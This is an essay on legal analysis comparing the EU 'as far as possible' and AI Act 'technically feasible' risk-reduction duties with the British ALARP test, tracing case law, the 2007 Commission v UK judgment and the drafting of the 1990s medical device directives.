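# "As far as possible" versus "as low as reasonably practicable" in EU medical device law and the AI Act

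## The competing formulas and how EU product law works

Safety laws oblige employers, operators and manufacturers to reduce the risks they create, but very few require zero risk. A surgical laser that can cut tissue, for example, can also burn someone. Each law therefore needs a stopping rule that defines when a maker may leave the remaining risk alone. British law requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which allows cost to be considered, but with a heavy bias toward safety. European Union law on medical devices requires manufacturers to reduce risk "as far as possible". The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, requires risk to be reduced "as far as technically feasible" in the design of high-risk AI systems, meaning systems in uses or products that the Act lists. Neither EU phrase mentions cost, and lawyers, manufacturers and standards writers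 have long disagreed about whether it may still be considered.

The competing formulas share a vocabulary. Van Vroonhoven's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* sets out the definitions that device makers use. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with its severity. If water on a staircase is the hazard, the risk is the chance that somebody slips on it together with how badly they fall. Residual risk is what remains after the maker has put control measures in place. Safety is "freedom from unacceptable risk", so whether a device is safe depends on which risks count as unacceptable. A device maker has to write its criteria for acceptable risk into a plan at the outset, so that it later judges the finished product against them.

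### The British computation

British statutes mostly say "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats that phrase and ALARP as interchangeable except in formal legal drafting. Both take their meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal decision. A miner had died when part of an underground roadway collapsed, and the Board argued that propping up all its roadways would cost too much.

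Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". If the owner shows a gross disproportion between the two, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice", it has met its duty. McDonald (2007), in *Being reasonable*, also quotes a sentence, omitted from shorter versions of the passage, that requires the owner to make this assessment before the accident.

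Asquith put the burden of proof on the owner in civil claims, and section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 puts it on the accused in criminal prosecutions. In practice, according to HSE's guide *ALARP "at a glance"*, inspectors start from the presumption that the duty-holder will take the measure, and the duty-holder has to argue why it should not. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), in the October 2025 edition of its guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, accepts lost profit from a power station outage as part of the sacrifice, but takes no account of whether the operator can afford the measure.

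The test also has an arithmetical form. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, gives it as a ratio of costs to benefits. Rearranged, the duty-holder must take a measure unless

C > D × B

where C is the cost of the measure, B is the money value of the risk it removes, and D is the disproportion factor. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis D equals 1. ALARP sets it higher, so a measure can cost more than it is worth and still be compulsory.

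HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis say that it has no algorithm for deciding how far the cost must exceed the benefit before the disproportion is "gross", and that the courts have given no authoritative guidance either. HSE does have rules of thumb from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, where John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for high ones.

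Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would cause £1 billion of harm, and a new safety system would halve that chance for the plant's remaining 20 years. The system would prevent £50,000 of expected harm a year, or £1 million in total without discounting. It costs £5 million. The operator may decline it if D is 2 or 3, but must install it if D is 10. The outcome therefore depends on the choice of D, which is the only number in the formula that nobody can measure.

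Neither HSE nor ONR accepts such a calculation as the sole argument, and in most cases nobody does one. Inspectors instead compare the duty-holder's precautions with relevant good practice, the controls that regulators already recognise as enough in similar circumstances. ONR tells its inspectors that best practice goes beyond what the law requires, and HSE calls it a fallacy that ALARP binds every firm to the unusually high standard of a few. The explicit weighing matters most for new technology and for complex plants with severe hazards, where there is no settled practice to follow.

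### Three bands of risk

Alongside the legal test, HSE divided risks into three bands, first for nuclear power and then, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), for every industry. In the top band, called intolerable or unacceptable, society would not accept the risk in return for the activity's ordinary benefits. In the middle band, people will tolerate a risk if it is ALARP. In the bottom band, called broadly acceptable, the risk resembles those of daily life, such as crossing a road. The 2001 document put the upper limit of the middle band at a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and its lower limit at 1 in a million for both.

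ONR's position is that the duty to reduce risk applies whatever the size of the risk, so it does not end at the bottom line of the bands. The regulator uses the bands to decide where to focus its attention. An operator whose risk falls in the lowest band can still be in breach for skipping a cheap improvement. ONR may also shut a plant if the risk remains unacceptable after the operator has done everything reasonably practicable.

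The boundaries are policy choices and can change. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), an independent review for the British government, explains how ONR set its lower benchmark for radiation outside a nuclear site. ONR took the 1-in-a-million risk, assumed a 5% added risk of death per sievert of radiation, and got 0.02 millisieverts a year, less than a hundredth of what an average person in Britain receives anyway. In a July 2026 consultation, ONR (2026) proposed raising the benchmark to 0.1 millisieverts, which by the same arithmetic is a risk of five in a million.

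### A contested word

The requirement that disproportion be "gross" has a weaker legal basis than its long use implies. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim and came 25 years before the 1974 Act. When the House of Lords considered that Act in *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990), Lord Jauncey spoke of weighing the likelihood of the risk against the means of eliminating it, "including cost", and in that passage he favoured neither side. In the Supreme Court in 2011, Lord Mance went further and called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. The Taskforce reported that lawyers disagree about whether that remark is binding.

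The Taskforce wanted to remove the word. It complained that nuclear operators and regulators had come to focus on "as low as" and forget "reasonably practicable", and it recommended secondary legislation that would ask only whether a measure is proportionate. The law firm Burges Salmon had lobbied for this. Writing for the firm in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025) says that the Taskforce's test is in substance the one the firm submitted, and that the change would affect much more than nuclear power.

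The UK government gave a narrower answer in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026). It would keep the phrase "grossly disproportionate" but promised to define it in legislation for nuclear employers by the end of 2026. Progress on the wider programme has been slow. In *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, Wangmo (2026) reported at the end of September that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had made significant headway and that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late. For now, HSE and ONR still apply the *Edwards* test.

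### The two EU formulas

Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires risks to be reduced as far as possible, which it defines as "the reduction of risks as far as possible without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ...". On its face, this definition excludes the burden on the manufacturer and leaves only a medical comparison between the device's benefits and risks to patients.

Article 9(5)(a) of the AI Act requires eliminating or reducing risks "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development". On its face, this replaces Asquith's weighing with the question of whether anyone can build a safer version.

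The difference between these texts and the British one looks large, and the European Commission once took the United Kingdom to court over it and lost. Yet practitioners do not always notice it. Van Vroonhoven, who convened the international working group on device risk management, explains "as low as reasonably practicable" as "technically feasible in practice". That is close to the reading Asquith rejected when he distinguished the practicable from the possible. If experts confuse the two formulas, a manufacturer's safety engineer probably will too.

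### How EU product law works

An EU product law of this type contains little technical detail. It sets safety goals, called essential requirements, that every product must meet before it goes on sale. The 2017 device regulation renames them general safety and performance requirements. "Reduce risks as far as possible" is one of these goals. It binds makers of hip implants and makers of thermometers alike, but doesn't specify how either should meet it.

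The detail comes from standards. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a technical standard that supports the law, and committees made up largely of industry experts draft it, often by adopting an international text. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, it is a harmonised standard. A product that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a maker that doesn't follow it has to prove from scratch that its product meets the law, and most prefer to rely on the presumption.

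Manufacturers of most of the lowest-risk medical devices declare conformity on their own responsibility. For other devices, an organisation called a notified body examines the manufacturer's documents and quality system and issues a certificate. Member states designate the notified bodies, most of which are private firms that charge the manufacturer for the work. Notified bodies read the standards closely because a standard gives them something more definite to audit against than the words "as far as possible". The AI Act also uses requirements, harmonised standards and notified bodies, but the makers of many high-risk systems may assess conformity themselves.

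Both EU laws also set the order in which a maker must act. Under the device regulation, the maker first eliminates or reduces risks through safe design and manufacture, then takes protection measures against risks it cannot eliminate, and finally gives users information and, where appropriate, training. For an electrically heated blanket, safe design would be a heating element that cannot get hot enough to burn skin, protection would be a thermal cut-out, and information would be a warning against use on numb limbs. The AI Act's list follows the same pattern. British regulators also set an order. ONR, for example, expects operators to prefer eliminating a hazard to reducing it, and reducing it to controlling it. But in Britain the test of reasonable practicability applies at every step. In the EU texts the strict wording applies to design, which is the first and usually the most expensive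 step, so a maker cannot avoid the cost of a redesign by printing a warning label.

The device regulation also requires makers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, which limits how far the strict wording reaches. In device standards, this term means the practice that a field currently and generally accepts as good, which need not be the most advanced solution. Van Vroonhoven relies on it to give "as far as possible" an end point, so that a maker can stop at a specific state-of-the-art solution where an international standard contains one. This is closer to relevant good practice in Britain than the wording of the two laws suggests. Cost may also re-enter the decision indirectly, since what a field accepts as good depends partly on what its firms have been able to afford.

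The system works smoothly only while the standard requires at least as much as the law. Suppose the law requires makers to reduce risk as far as possible, but a harmonised standard lets them stop once further measures cost too much. The blanket maker follows the standard and leaves out the cut-out because of its cost. Authorities must presume that the blanket is lawful, even though the maker has omitted a feasible measure that the regulation, read literally, requires. The presumption can be rebutted, so a court could still find the maker in breach. The notified body has to choose whether to audit against the standard or the law.

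The committee of experts that writes a standard cannot relax a duty that legislators enacted. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to the standard, and the Commission can then refuse to cite it, cite it with restrictions or withdraw the citation. A milder remedy is an annex to the European edition that lists each content deviation, a point on which following the standard does not fully satisfy the law. The 2012 European edition of ISO 14971, the main risk management standard for medical devices, included such a list. A standard stricter than the law does not create this conflict, because a manufacturer that finds it excessive can prove conformity another way.

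## The British "reasonably practicable" test before the European Court of Justice

In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (C-127/05, 2007), the European Commission argued that British law gave workers less protection than an EU directive required, because it let employers stop reducing risk at what is "reasonably practicable". The case concerned workplaces, not products, but it tested the British formula directly against EU law. The European Court of Justice dismissed the action because the Commission had not proved its claim, and did not rule on whether an employer may weigh cost against safety. British officials nevertheless announced that the Court had upheld their test. The Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they decide, thought that employers may not weigh cost against safety.

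### The directive and the refused clause

Ministers from the member states adopted Directive 89/391 (the Framework Directive) on 12 June 1989. It sets minimum protection for workers across the EU, and the European Commission has counted 23 further directives that build on it. Article 5(1) obliges the employer to keep workers safe and healthy "in every aspect related to the work". Article 5(4) lets a member state excuse employers in cases of force majeure, meaning unusual and unforeseeable circumstances beyond their control, or exceptional events whose consequences they could not have avoided even with "all due care". Neither paragraph mentions cost, but a recital in the preamble states that improving workers' safety "should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations".

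Britain already had a general duty in section 2(1) of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Breach of the duty is a crime. The government at the time thought the Act largely satisfied the directive and left the phrase in place.

The directive's drafters had considered the phrase "reasonably practicable" and rejected it. Early European directives on worker safety included the phrase. According to the HESA Newsletter (2007), a trade union periodical, Britain lost its veto in 1986, when a treaty amendment allowed ministers to adopt such laws by qualified majority. In *Conclusioni Avvocato generale, 18 gennaio 2007, C-127/05*, Advocate General Paolo Mengozzi (2007) used the case documents to reconstruct the later negotiations. At a working party in June 1988, the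 British and Irish delegations asked for a "reasonably practicable" clause. They said their judges have to apply statutes literally, so an unqualified duty would be stricter for employers in common-law countries than on the Continent. The negotiators discussed several ways to address this concern and chose a general clause, which became Article 5(4).

*"Reasonably practicable" clause flouts the framework directive*, an article by Laurent Vogel of the European trade unions' research institute (ETUI-REHS), cites minutes of these talks in which the Belgian delegation called a cost-benefit criterion unacceptable. When ministers adopted the directive, the Council and the Commission jointly declared that Article 5(4) was there to help the common-law countries with their legal problem and did not permit a lower level of protection. In a separate statement, the Commission said that the reference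 to exceptional events did not leave employers free to decide whether to apply a measure in view of the time, difficulty and expense involved. This wording is very close to the "money, time or trouble" of *Edwards*, and the Commission was probably responding to the British test. Its statement is the clearest evidence in the drafting history against weighing cost, but it was made by one institution in the minutes and is not part of the law the ministers adopted.

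### The Commission's complaint

The Commission opened proceedings with a formal notice in September 1997, and the Scottish TUC, a trade union federation, supplied it with examples of how the clause was applied. The United Kingdom replied with a selection of British judgments. After a further warning in 2003, the Commission sued in March 2005.

Its complaint mixed the question of how far an employer must go to prevent accidents with the question of who is liable for accidents that happen anyway. Suppose an employer fits a good guardrail to a platform and trains everybody who works there, but a worker climbs over the rail and falls. The question of liability is whether the employer is responsible for the injury. If the employer never fitted the rail because it was expensive, the question is how far its duty to prevent accidents extends. The British and EU formulas seem to differ on the extent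 of that duty.

The Commission focused mainly on liability. It accepted that no employer can provide a risk-free workplace, but argued that Article 5(1) makes the employer responsible for any harm that occurs there, regardless of fault. In its view, the only exception was force majeure, which the Court should interpret narrowly. British law allowed a much wider exception, because an employer could avoid responsibility by showing that the preventive measures were grossly disproportionate to the risk. According to the Commission, British courts weighed the measures against the risk even where the harm was entirely foreseeable.

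The Commission relied on the preamble for its argument about cost, but the recital supports that argument less than it first appears to. British law makes employers pay for measures that cost more than the risk they remove, so it is hard to say that the law generally subordinates safety to economics. The test also weighs time and trouble, which are not purely economic. But when the test does excuse an employer, the burden of the measure has prevailed over the worker's safety, and the recital can be read as ruling that out.

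### The British defence

The United Kingdom denied that the directive dealt with liability. In its view, Article 5(1) specified who owes the duty and left each state to decide whether to enforce it through criminal or civil law, and who should bear the cost of accidents. Britain had chosen criminal law. It argued that prosecution deters employers better than damages, which they can insure against, and pointed out that injured workers could still claim social security benefits or sue for negligence.

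On the extent of the duty, the government said that it was absolute only in form. Its real content, the government argued, came from Articles 6 to 12 of the directive and from proportionality, the general principle of EU law that a burden must not go beyond what its aim requires. The government added that some of the more specific directives referred to measures that were practicable or appropriate, and that the treaty article behind the directive authorised only minimum requirements, to be implemented gradually.

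The government also stressed that its test gave employers little room. The employer had to prove gross disproportion, and the courts judged the matter objectively, without regard to the employer's finances. This answers the worry that businesses could avoid a measure by claiming they could not afford it, but not the Commission's main objection about cost, because the courts still considered what the measure itself would cost.

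ETUI-REHS gives an example of the difference. In *Latimer v AEC Ltd* (1953), a film of oil had made a factory floor slippery. Nobody doubted that the employer could have closed the factory until the floor was safe, but the judges held that it did not have to, because the likely harm was a fall and closure would have been expensive. They indicated that the threat of a fire would have changed the result.

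Agence Europe's *Commission's arguments against United Kingdom on health and safety at work* (2007) reported that a British government spokesman defended the clause outside court with the example of an employee who ignores a warning sign, breaks down a locked door, climbs onto a flat roof and falls off. Without the clause, the spokesman argued, a British court would have to convict the employer, who had done everything reasonable but had not eliminated the risk. This is a fair argument against liability without fault, but it does not show that the test must take cost into account. A law could also spare that employer by requiring only measures that are technically possible.

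Britain's other main argument was its safety record. It gave the Court accident statistics for 1994 to 2000 in which it was consistently below the EU average. ETUI-REHS replied that employers under-report accidents. A 2006 HSE publication estimated about 1,300 accidents causing at least three days' incapacity per 100,000 workers, compared with 412 in employers' own reports. Vogel also conceded that a safety system has too many parts for anyone to attribute its results, good or bad, to one clause. He is surely right, so we can learn almost nothing about the test from the statistics.

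As a fallback, the government argued that "reasonably practicable" meant the same as force majeure in Article 5(4). *Latimer* makes this difficult to accept, because an oily floor is neither unforeseeable nor beyond the employer's control.

### The Advocate General's opinion

Mengozzi delivered his opinion on 18 January 2007. He understood the Commission to be complaining only about liability, and he rejected its theory. Article 5(4) opens by stating that the directive does not restrict an option open to member states. He found it implausible that legislators would use such a sentence to impose no-fault liability by implication, especially on countries such as Britain that had little experience of it. In his view, Article 5(4) merely clarified the duty in Article 5(1), and an employer was responsible only if it had breached that duty. He advised the Court to dismiss the action.

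To reach this conclusion, Mengozzi had to work out what the duty required, and this part of his opinion is much less favourable to Britain. An employer who must "ensure" safety has to take every measure necessary for it. Under Article 6, the employer must also keep up with technical progress. But the same article refers to risks that "cannot be avoided" and to replacing the dangerous with the "less dangerous", so the duty does not require zero risk. Mengozzi concluded that the employer must prevent or limit all foreseeable risks as far as possible ("nella misura del possibile"), taking account of the state of technology.

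Mengozzi returned to this near the end, in case the judges read the complaint as also covering the extent of the duty. He reasoned that if employers must reduce risk as far as possible, the test is whether it is "objectively speaking, technically feasible" to eliminate or reduce the risk (in the English version, quoted by McDonald). The British test is less strict because it lets employers weigh costs against harm even for risks they could eliminate. The government had said that this balancing rarely favours the employer. Mengozzi replied that, even so, it did not seem permissible in a system that puts the protection of workers before business. He cited the preamble and the principle in Article 6 that employers should adapt work to the individual. He said the Commission should win if the complaint covered the extent of the duty.

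This reasoning takes up only a few paragraphs, and Mengozzi described it as an outline. He did not respond to the argument from proportionality, which was the government's best on this point. He also left open what counts as a technically feasible measure. An employer can always remove a risk by stopping the work. If stopping counts, the test leads back to the zero-risk duty he had just rejected. If it doesn't, a judge has to decide how much disruption a measure may cause before it amounts to stopping, and it is hard to see how to do that without considering cost. In *Latimer*, for instance, the judge would have to decide whether closing the factory for a day was a feasible precaution or an abandonment of the business.

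### What the Court decided

In its judgment of 14 June 2007, the European Court of Justice agreed with its Advocate General that Article 5(1) lays down a general duty of safety but does not specify any form of liability, let alone liability without fault. The Commission had argued that the refusal of the British and Irish clause proved that legislators wanted liability without fault. The Court answered that the two delegations had proposed the clause to solve a problem with literal interpretation in common-law systems, so its refusal could not by itself prove this. The judges did not discuss whether the refusal showed that legislators had rejected the weighing of cost, which is a separate and more natural inference.

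The Court then turned to the extent of the duty, an issue it thought the Commission "seems" to have raised too. The Commission had made its own position very difficult to defend by calling the duty absolute while accepting that it did not require zero risk. It even accepted that an employer, after assessing the risks, might find them so small that no precautions were necessary. When asked, in effect, what the duty then consisted of, the Commission returned to liability, saying that the employer would remain responsible if an accident happened.

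The Court found that the Commission had not explained how far the duty extends, which determines whether "so far as is reasonably practicable" limits it. Nor had the Commission shown how a clause about criminal liability could affect the scope of the general duty. In an action of this kind, the Commission has to prove the infringement and cannot rely on presumptions. The Court therefore held that the Commission had not established its case "to the requisite legal standard" and ordered it to pay the costs.

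The result is odd given Mengozzi's opinion, in which he advised the judges to uphold the complaint if they read it as covering the extent of the duty. They did read it that way, at least for the sake of argument, but dismissed it. They did not mention his technical-feasibility test, which would have supplied the definition they found missing. They may have disagreed with him, but the more likely explanation is procedural, because they criticised the Commission for failing to clarify its own interpretation, and the Commission had never argued for his test.

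Stewart (2007), in *The Oracle has spoken*, a commentary for Scottish lawyers, blames the Commission's tactics. The Commission could not contest what the British government told the Court about British law. He suggests that it should have waited for a dispute between British parties, whose lawyers knew that law, and let a national court refer the question to Luxembourg. Much of the government's account was open to challenge. For example, Mengozzi had suggested that the criminal test might not matter if the ordinary civil duty of care was as wide as the directive required. ETUI-REHS pointed out that British courts apply the same test in both kinds of case, and *Edwards* was itself a civil claim.

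### What the ruling left open

Each side described the ruling as broader than it was. The Health and Safety Executive's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), a press release issued the same day, announced that the Court had upheld a key element of British safety law. The unions were alarmed for the same reason, and ETUI-REHS's *ETUC fears for recent ECJ judgement on workers' health and safety* (2007) reported that the ruling "accepts" financial limits on the employer's duty. The judgment contains no such finding. The Court dismissed the Commission's action because the Commission had not adequately proved its case, as stated in the heading of the European Court of Justice's own press release, *La Corte respinge il ricorso della Commissione contro la clausola* (2007).

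The opinion therefore remains the fullest treatment of cost in the case, but its authority is limited. An Advocate General's opinion binds nobody, and the CMS law firm note *Health & Safety* explains that the judges may choose whether to follow it. A passage becomes part of the Court's reasoning when a judgment adopts it. Here the judges adopted one passage, Mengozzi's reading of Article 5(4), and nothing he wrote about cost. McDonald, a barrister writing that August, still called the opinion "highly persuasive". He advised claimants to cite it in British courts and expected the Court to accept the argument if the Commission tried again. That expectation seems optimistic, given that the judges had already seen the argument and did not take it up.

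Applying the opinion to other fields also requires caution. Mengozzi was interpreting a duty on employers, in a directive with its own preamble and drafting history. The English version of his opinion shares the phrase "technically feasible" with the AI Act, but that phrase was the translator's choice. Mengozzi wrote in Italian, of an "objective technical possibility". His reasoning that a duty to reduce risk as far as possible leaves no place for a cost-benefit test does carry over.

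Ireland had asked for the clause alongside Britain in 1988, but in 2005 it avoided the dispute by keeping the phrase "reasonably practicable" and redefining it to fit the force majeure exception, apparently with the Commission's approval, according to Stewart. He also thought the judgment left room to argue that British regulations based on the more specific directives needed a similarly narrow reading. The directive no longer applies to the 1974 Act because Britain has left the EU, but Article 5(1) still binds the member states.

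The wording may not have mattered much in practice. British unions were divided over it. UNISON, a large public-service union, wanted the defence abolished and said employers used it as an excuse for doing little or nothing. But an official of Prospect, the safety inspectors' union, told ETUI-REHS that the phrase had never limited inspectors' ability to act against an employer, and that the real obstacles were too few inspectors and low fines. Stewart agreed that the defence hardly ever succeeds in prosecutions under section 2, and wondered why the government had fought so hard to keep it. People inside HSE told him they were worried about inspectors' everyday decisions about what is reasonable, almost none of which reach a court.

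## "As far as possible" in the medical device directives of the 1990s

Three directives of the 1990s already required medical device makers to reduce risks "as far as possible" when the Commission took Britain to court over workplace safety. Directive 90/385 covered active implants such as pacemakers, Directive 93/42 covered most other devices, and Directive 98/79 covered in vitro diagnostics, which test samples taken from the body. But the preamble of Directive 93/42 also called for "economical considerations" in applying its requirements, which is nearly the opposite of the preamble that Advocate General Mengozzi relied on in the British case.

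### From listed hazards to a general duty

*Council Directive of 20 June 1990 on the approximation of the laws* (Council of the European Communities, 1990), known as Directive 90/385, was the first device law to follow the EU's model of essential requirements and harmonised standards. It contains no general duty to reduce every risk. Section 6 of its first annex requires designs to comply with "safety principles" and to take account of the state of the art, but does not list the principles. Section 8 requires makers to "remove or minimize" particular risks "as far as possible", including electrical leakage, overheating, magnetic fields, interference from defibrillators, and the ageing of a device that cannot be serviced once implanted.

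Three years later, the Council's *Council Directive 93/42/EEC of 14 June 1993 concerning medical devices* (1993) made the duty general. Three sections of its Annex I matter here. Under section 1, a device must not compromise the patient's condition or anyone's safety, and its risks must be "acceptable risks when weighed against the benefits to the patient". They must also be "compatible with a high level of protection of health and safety". Under section 6, any undesirable side-effect must be "an acceptable risk when weighed against the performances intended". Section 2 requires the maker to follow three principles in order:

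1. "eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible (inherently safe design and construction)";
2. where appropriate, "take adequate protection measures", including alarms if necessary, against risks that it cannot eliminate;
3. "inform users of the residual risks" that remain because the protection falls short.

Sections 1 and 6 require risks to be weighed against the patient's benefit and the device's performance, but the first step of section 2 involves no weighing. A device can therefore pass section 1 and fail section 2. For example, the benefits of a surgical laser may easily outweigh the burns it causes, but if a better shield would prevent some of those burns, section 2 on its face requires the shield.

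The more specific requirements of Annex I repeat the phrase for particular risks:

| Section | Risk | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6 | Substances getting into the device by accident | "as much as possible" |
| 8.1 | Infection of patients, users and others | "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" |
| 9.2 | Injury from physical features, environmental conditions, interference between devices, and ageing where maintenance is impossible | "remove or minimize as far as is possible" |
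| 11.1.1 | Radiation exposure in general | "as far as possible compatible with the intended purpose" |
| 11.3.1 | Stray or scattered radiation | "as far as possible" |
| 12.1 | A single fault in a programmable electronic system | "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" |
| 12.6 | Accidental electric shock | "avoid, as far as possible" |
| 12.8.2 | Accidental release of dangerous energy | "prevent, as far as possible" |

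The directives use different wording for other risks. Makers must "minimize" the risk of fire, reduce the risk from leaking substances "to a minimum", and bring noise and vibration down to "the lowest possible level", taking account of the means available. The drafters probably treated these expressions as equivalent, since it is hard to believe they wanted makers to work harder against electric shock than against fire. It is therefore risky to rely heavily on the exact words. However, the drafters did use a softer term, "where practicable", when they required warning displays on devices that emit hazardous radiation.

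In April 1995 the Commission proposed a separate law for diagnostics, which the European Parliament (1995) summarised as another set of essential requirements. It became Directive 98/79, and sections A.1 and A.2 of its Annex I correspond to sections 1 and 2 of Directive 93/42. Legislators amended the implant directive in 1993 and 2007 but never added the three principles. As a result, makers of pacemakers had a less general duty on paper than makers of bandages, even though a pacemaker's failure can kill.

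### The drafting record

The Commission's original proposal for Directive 93/42, dated August 1991, was milder than the law ministers adopted. The Deutscher Bundestag reprinted it in its *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Gesundheit* (1992). Draft section 1 required makers to reduce risks to an acceptable level ("auf ein vertretbares Maß") compatible with a high level of protection. Draft section 2 referred only to principles of integrated safety and the state of the art. The German equivalent of "as far as possible" appeared many times in the draft, but only in the specific requirements. There it also applied to fire and leaking substances, for which the final English text uses "minimize" and "to a minimum".

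The general duty therefore entered the text between August 1991 and June 1993. During that time the Parliament was broadly satisfied with the proposal but adopted a number of amendments, according to its later file on *In vitro diagnostic medical devices* (1994). The Commission issued an amended proposal, which the University of Pittsburgh's archive of EU documents dates to 28 July 1992. In October 1992 the Bundestag's health committee unanimously asked the German government to press for the "minimisation principle" of German radiation protection law, under which exposure must be as low as possible even when it is already below the legal limits. The committee recorded that it had not discussed costs. Its request may have contributed to the stricter wording, but the 1991 draft already applied "as far as possible" to unnecessary radiation.

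Neither the Commission's memorandum nor the preamble of the adopted directive gives a reason for the phrase. The memorandum's one sentence on Annex I says that the annex largely takes over the provisions of Directive 90/385. That accounts for many of the specific requirements, but not for the general duty in section 2, which Directive 90/385 does not contain.

The wording almost certainly came from machinery law. *Council Directive of 14 June 1989 on the approximation of the laws* (1989), known as the Machinery Directive, obliges machine makers to "eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible", then to take protection measures, and then to inform users of the residual risks. The device version is nearly a copy, but it drops the instruction to indicate any need for training or protective equipment and adds the reference to alarms. The machinery list stands under the heading "Principles of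 safety integration", and the 1991 device draft required "integrated safety", so the negotiators may just have spelled out principles that the Commission already had in mind. No document in this record confirms the borrowing, but the sentences are so similar that coincidence is unlikely.

If the phrase did come from machinery law, its original context is evidence against reading it as excluding cost. The Machinery Directive aimed to eliminate "any risk of accident" over a machine's lifetime. It used the phrase to soften this ideal of zero risk: where the state of the art put an objective out of reach, manufacturers had to approach it as far as possible. The preamble also called for applying the requirements "with discernment", taking account of "technical and economic requirements". Ministers adopted this text two days after the Framework Directive, which, by contrast, warned employers against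 economic considerations.

### The recital on economic considerations

Directive 93/42 has two recitals on cost. One resembles the machinery recital and concerns the essential requirements as a whole. Under the other, all the requirements in the annexes, "including any reference to 'minimizing' or 'reducing' risk", must be interpreted and applied in a way that takes account of existing technology and practice, and of "technical and economical considerations compatible with a high level of protection".

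The 1991 proposal contained a version of the first recital, without the condition about a high level of protection. The second recital is missing from the place in the proposal where it stands in the final text. Negotiators therefore seem to have added the strict general duty and an instruction to read such duties with cost in mind during the same two years. They may have intended the two to go together, although the drafts do not prove it.

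Recitals explain why legislators adopted a law, and courts use them to interpret unclear provisions, but they create no duties or exemptions. The European Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from a law's actual provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), it added that a preamble cannot support an interpretation clearly contrary to the wording of those provisions. Annex I of Directive 93/42 is binding because Article 3 requires devices to meet it. The recital therefore cannot make cost relevant if section 2 clearly excludes it, but it can settle the meaning if section 2 is ambiguous.

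Under the strict reading, which the Commission later adopted, section 2 is clear. An expensive measure is still possible, so a manufacturer who omits it has not reduced the risk as far as possible. The only weighing in Annex I, in sections 1 and 6, is medical, and a recital cannot add a financial one.

Notified bodies and manufacturers defended the opposite reading in the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014), which the Commission did not accept. Much of the working group, including van Vroonhoven, then at Philips, represented manufacturers, who had an obvious interest in the outcome. The group argued that disregarding economics did not fit the directive's objective, since the recital had been in the directive from the beginning. It also warned that a duty with no stopping point could make devices too expensive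 for many patients. It cited the EU institutions' drafting guide and a Court ruling, C-219/11, to show that recitals are part of the legal text. But a recital can be part of the text without being binding, so these sources do not establish the group's reading.

A better argument for the group's conclusion is that "possible" is ambiguous. It can mean possible at any price, or possible for a firm that has to make and sell the product. The recital directly addresses this ambiguity and mentions the word "reducing". If cost could never affect how far a maker reduces risk, it is difficult to see why the recital refers to economic considerations. The reading that takes cost into account therefore seems stronger for Directive 93/42. Mengozzi's reasoning about employers is also hard to apply here, because the preamble in his case supported excluding cost and this one contradicts that.

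This reading still doesn't make the directive equivalent to ALARP. Suppose the maker of a heart monitor could halve an already tiny risk of electric shock with much more expensive insulation. It must use that insulation on the strict reading, whereas the cost-tolerant reading lets it keep the cheaper type, but only if this already gives a high level of protection. If it doesn't, the maker can't reject better insulation because of cost, however disproportionate. Once protection is high, the maker might refuse a measure that British law would impose, because the recital doesn't require the cost to be grossly disproportionate. The result therefore depends on what counts as a high level of protection, which the directive doesn't define.

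### The 2007 amendment

Parliament and the Council had a chance to settle the matter in Directive 2007/47, which revised the device directives in September 2007, less than three months after the Court's judgment in the British case. The Commission had proposed the revision to improve implementation, not because of cost, and called the overall experience with Directive 93/42 "extremely positive" (EU Monitor, *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2005)681*, 2005).

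Legislators left section 2 unchanged but extended "as far as possible" to use error. Section 1 of the Council's 1993 directive, as amended, also requires makers to reduce "as far as possible" the risk of use error arising from a device's ergonomic features and the environment in which people use it, and to consider the training and physical condition of the intended users. If a nurse can connect a feeding tube to an intravenous line because the connectors fit, the maker can no longer treat this simply as the nurse's mistake. A new section 6a required a clinical evaluation as part of showing conformity. Legislators added the same requirement to the implant directive, along with a rule that makers validate software according to the state of the art, but none of these changes addressed cost.

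### Scoring risks before 2010

Manufacturers had little reason to study the recital because they worked mainly from standards. The first standard, EN 1441, covered only risk analysis. Van Vroonhoven complains that the directives gave little guidance on the later steps or on which residual risks were acceptable. The international standards committee reissued EN 1441 with minimal editing as ISO 14971-1 in 1998. In 2000 it published the first edition of ISO 14971, which covered the whole process from risk analysis to monitoring after sale. A second edition followed in 2007.

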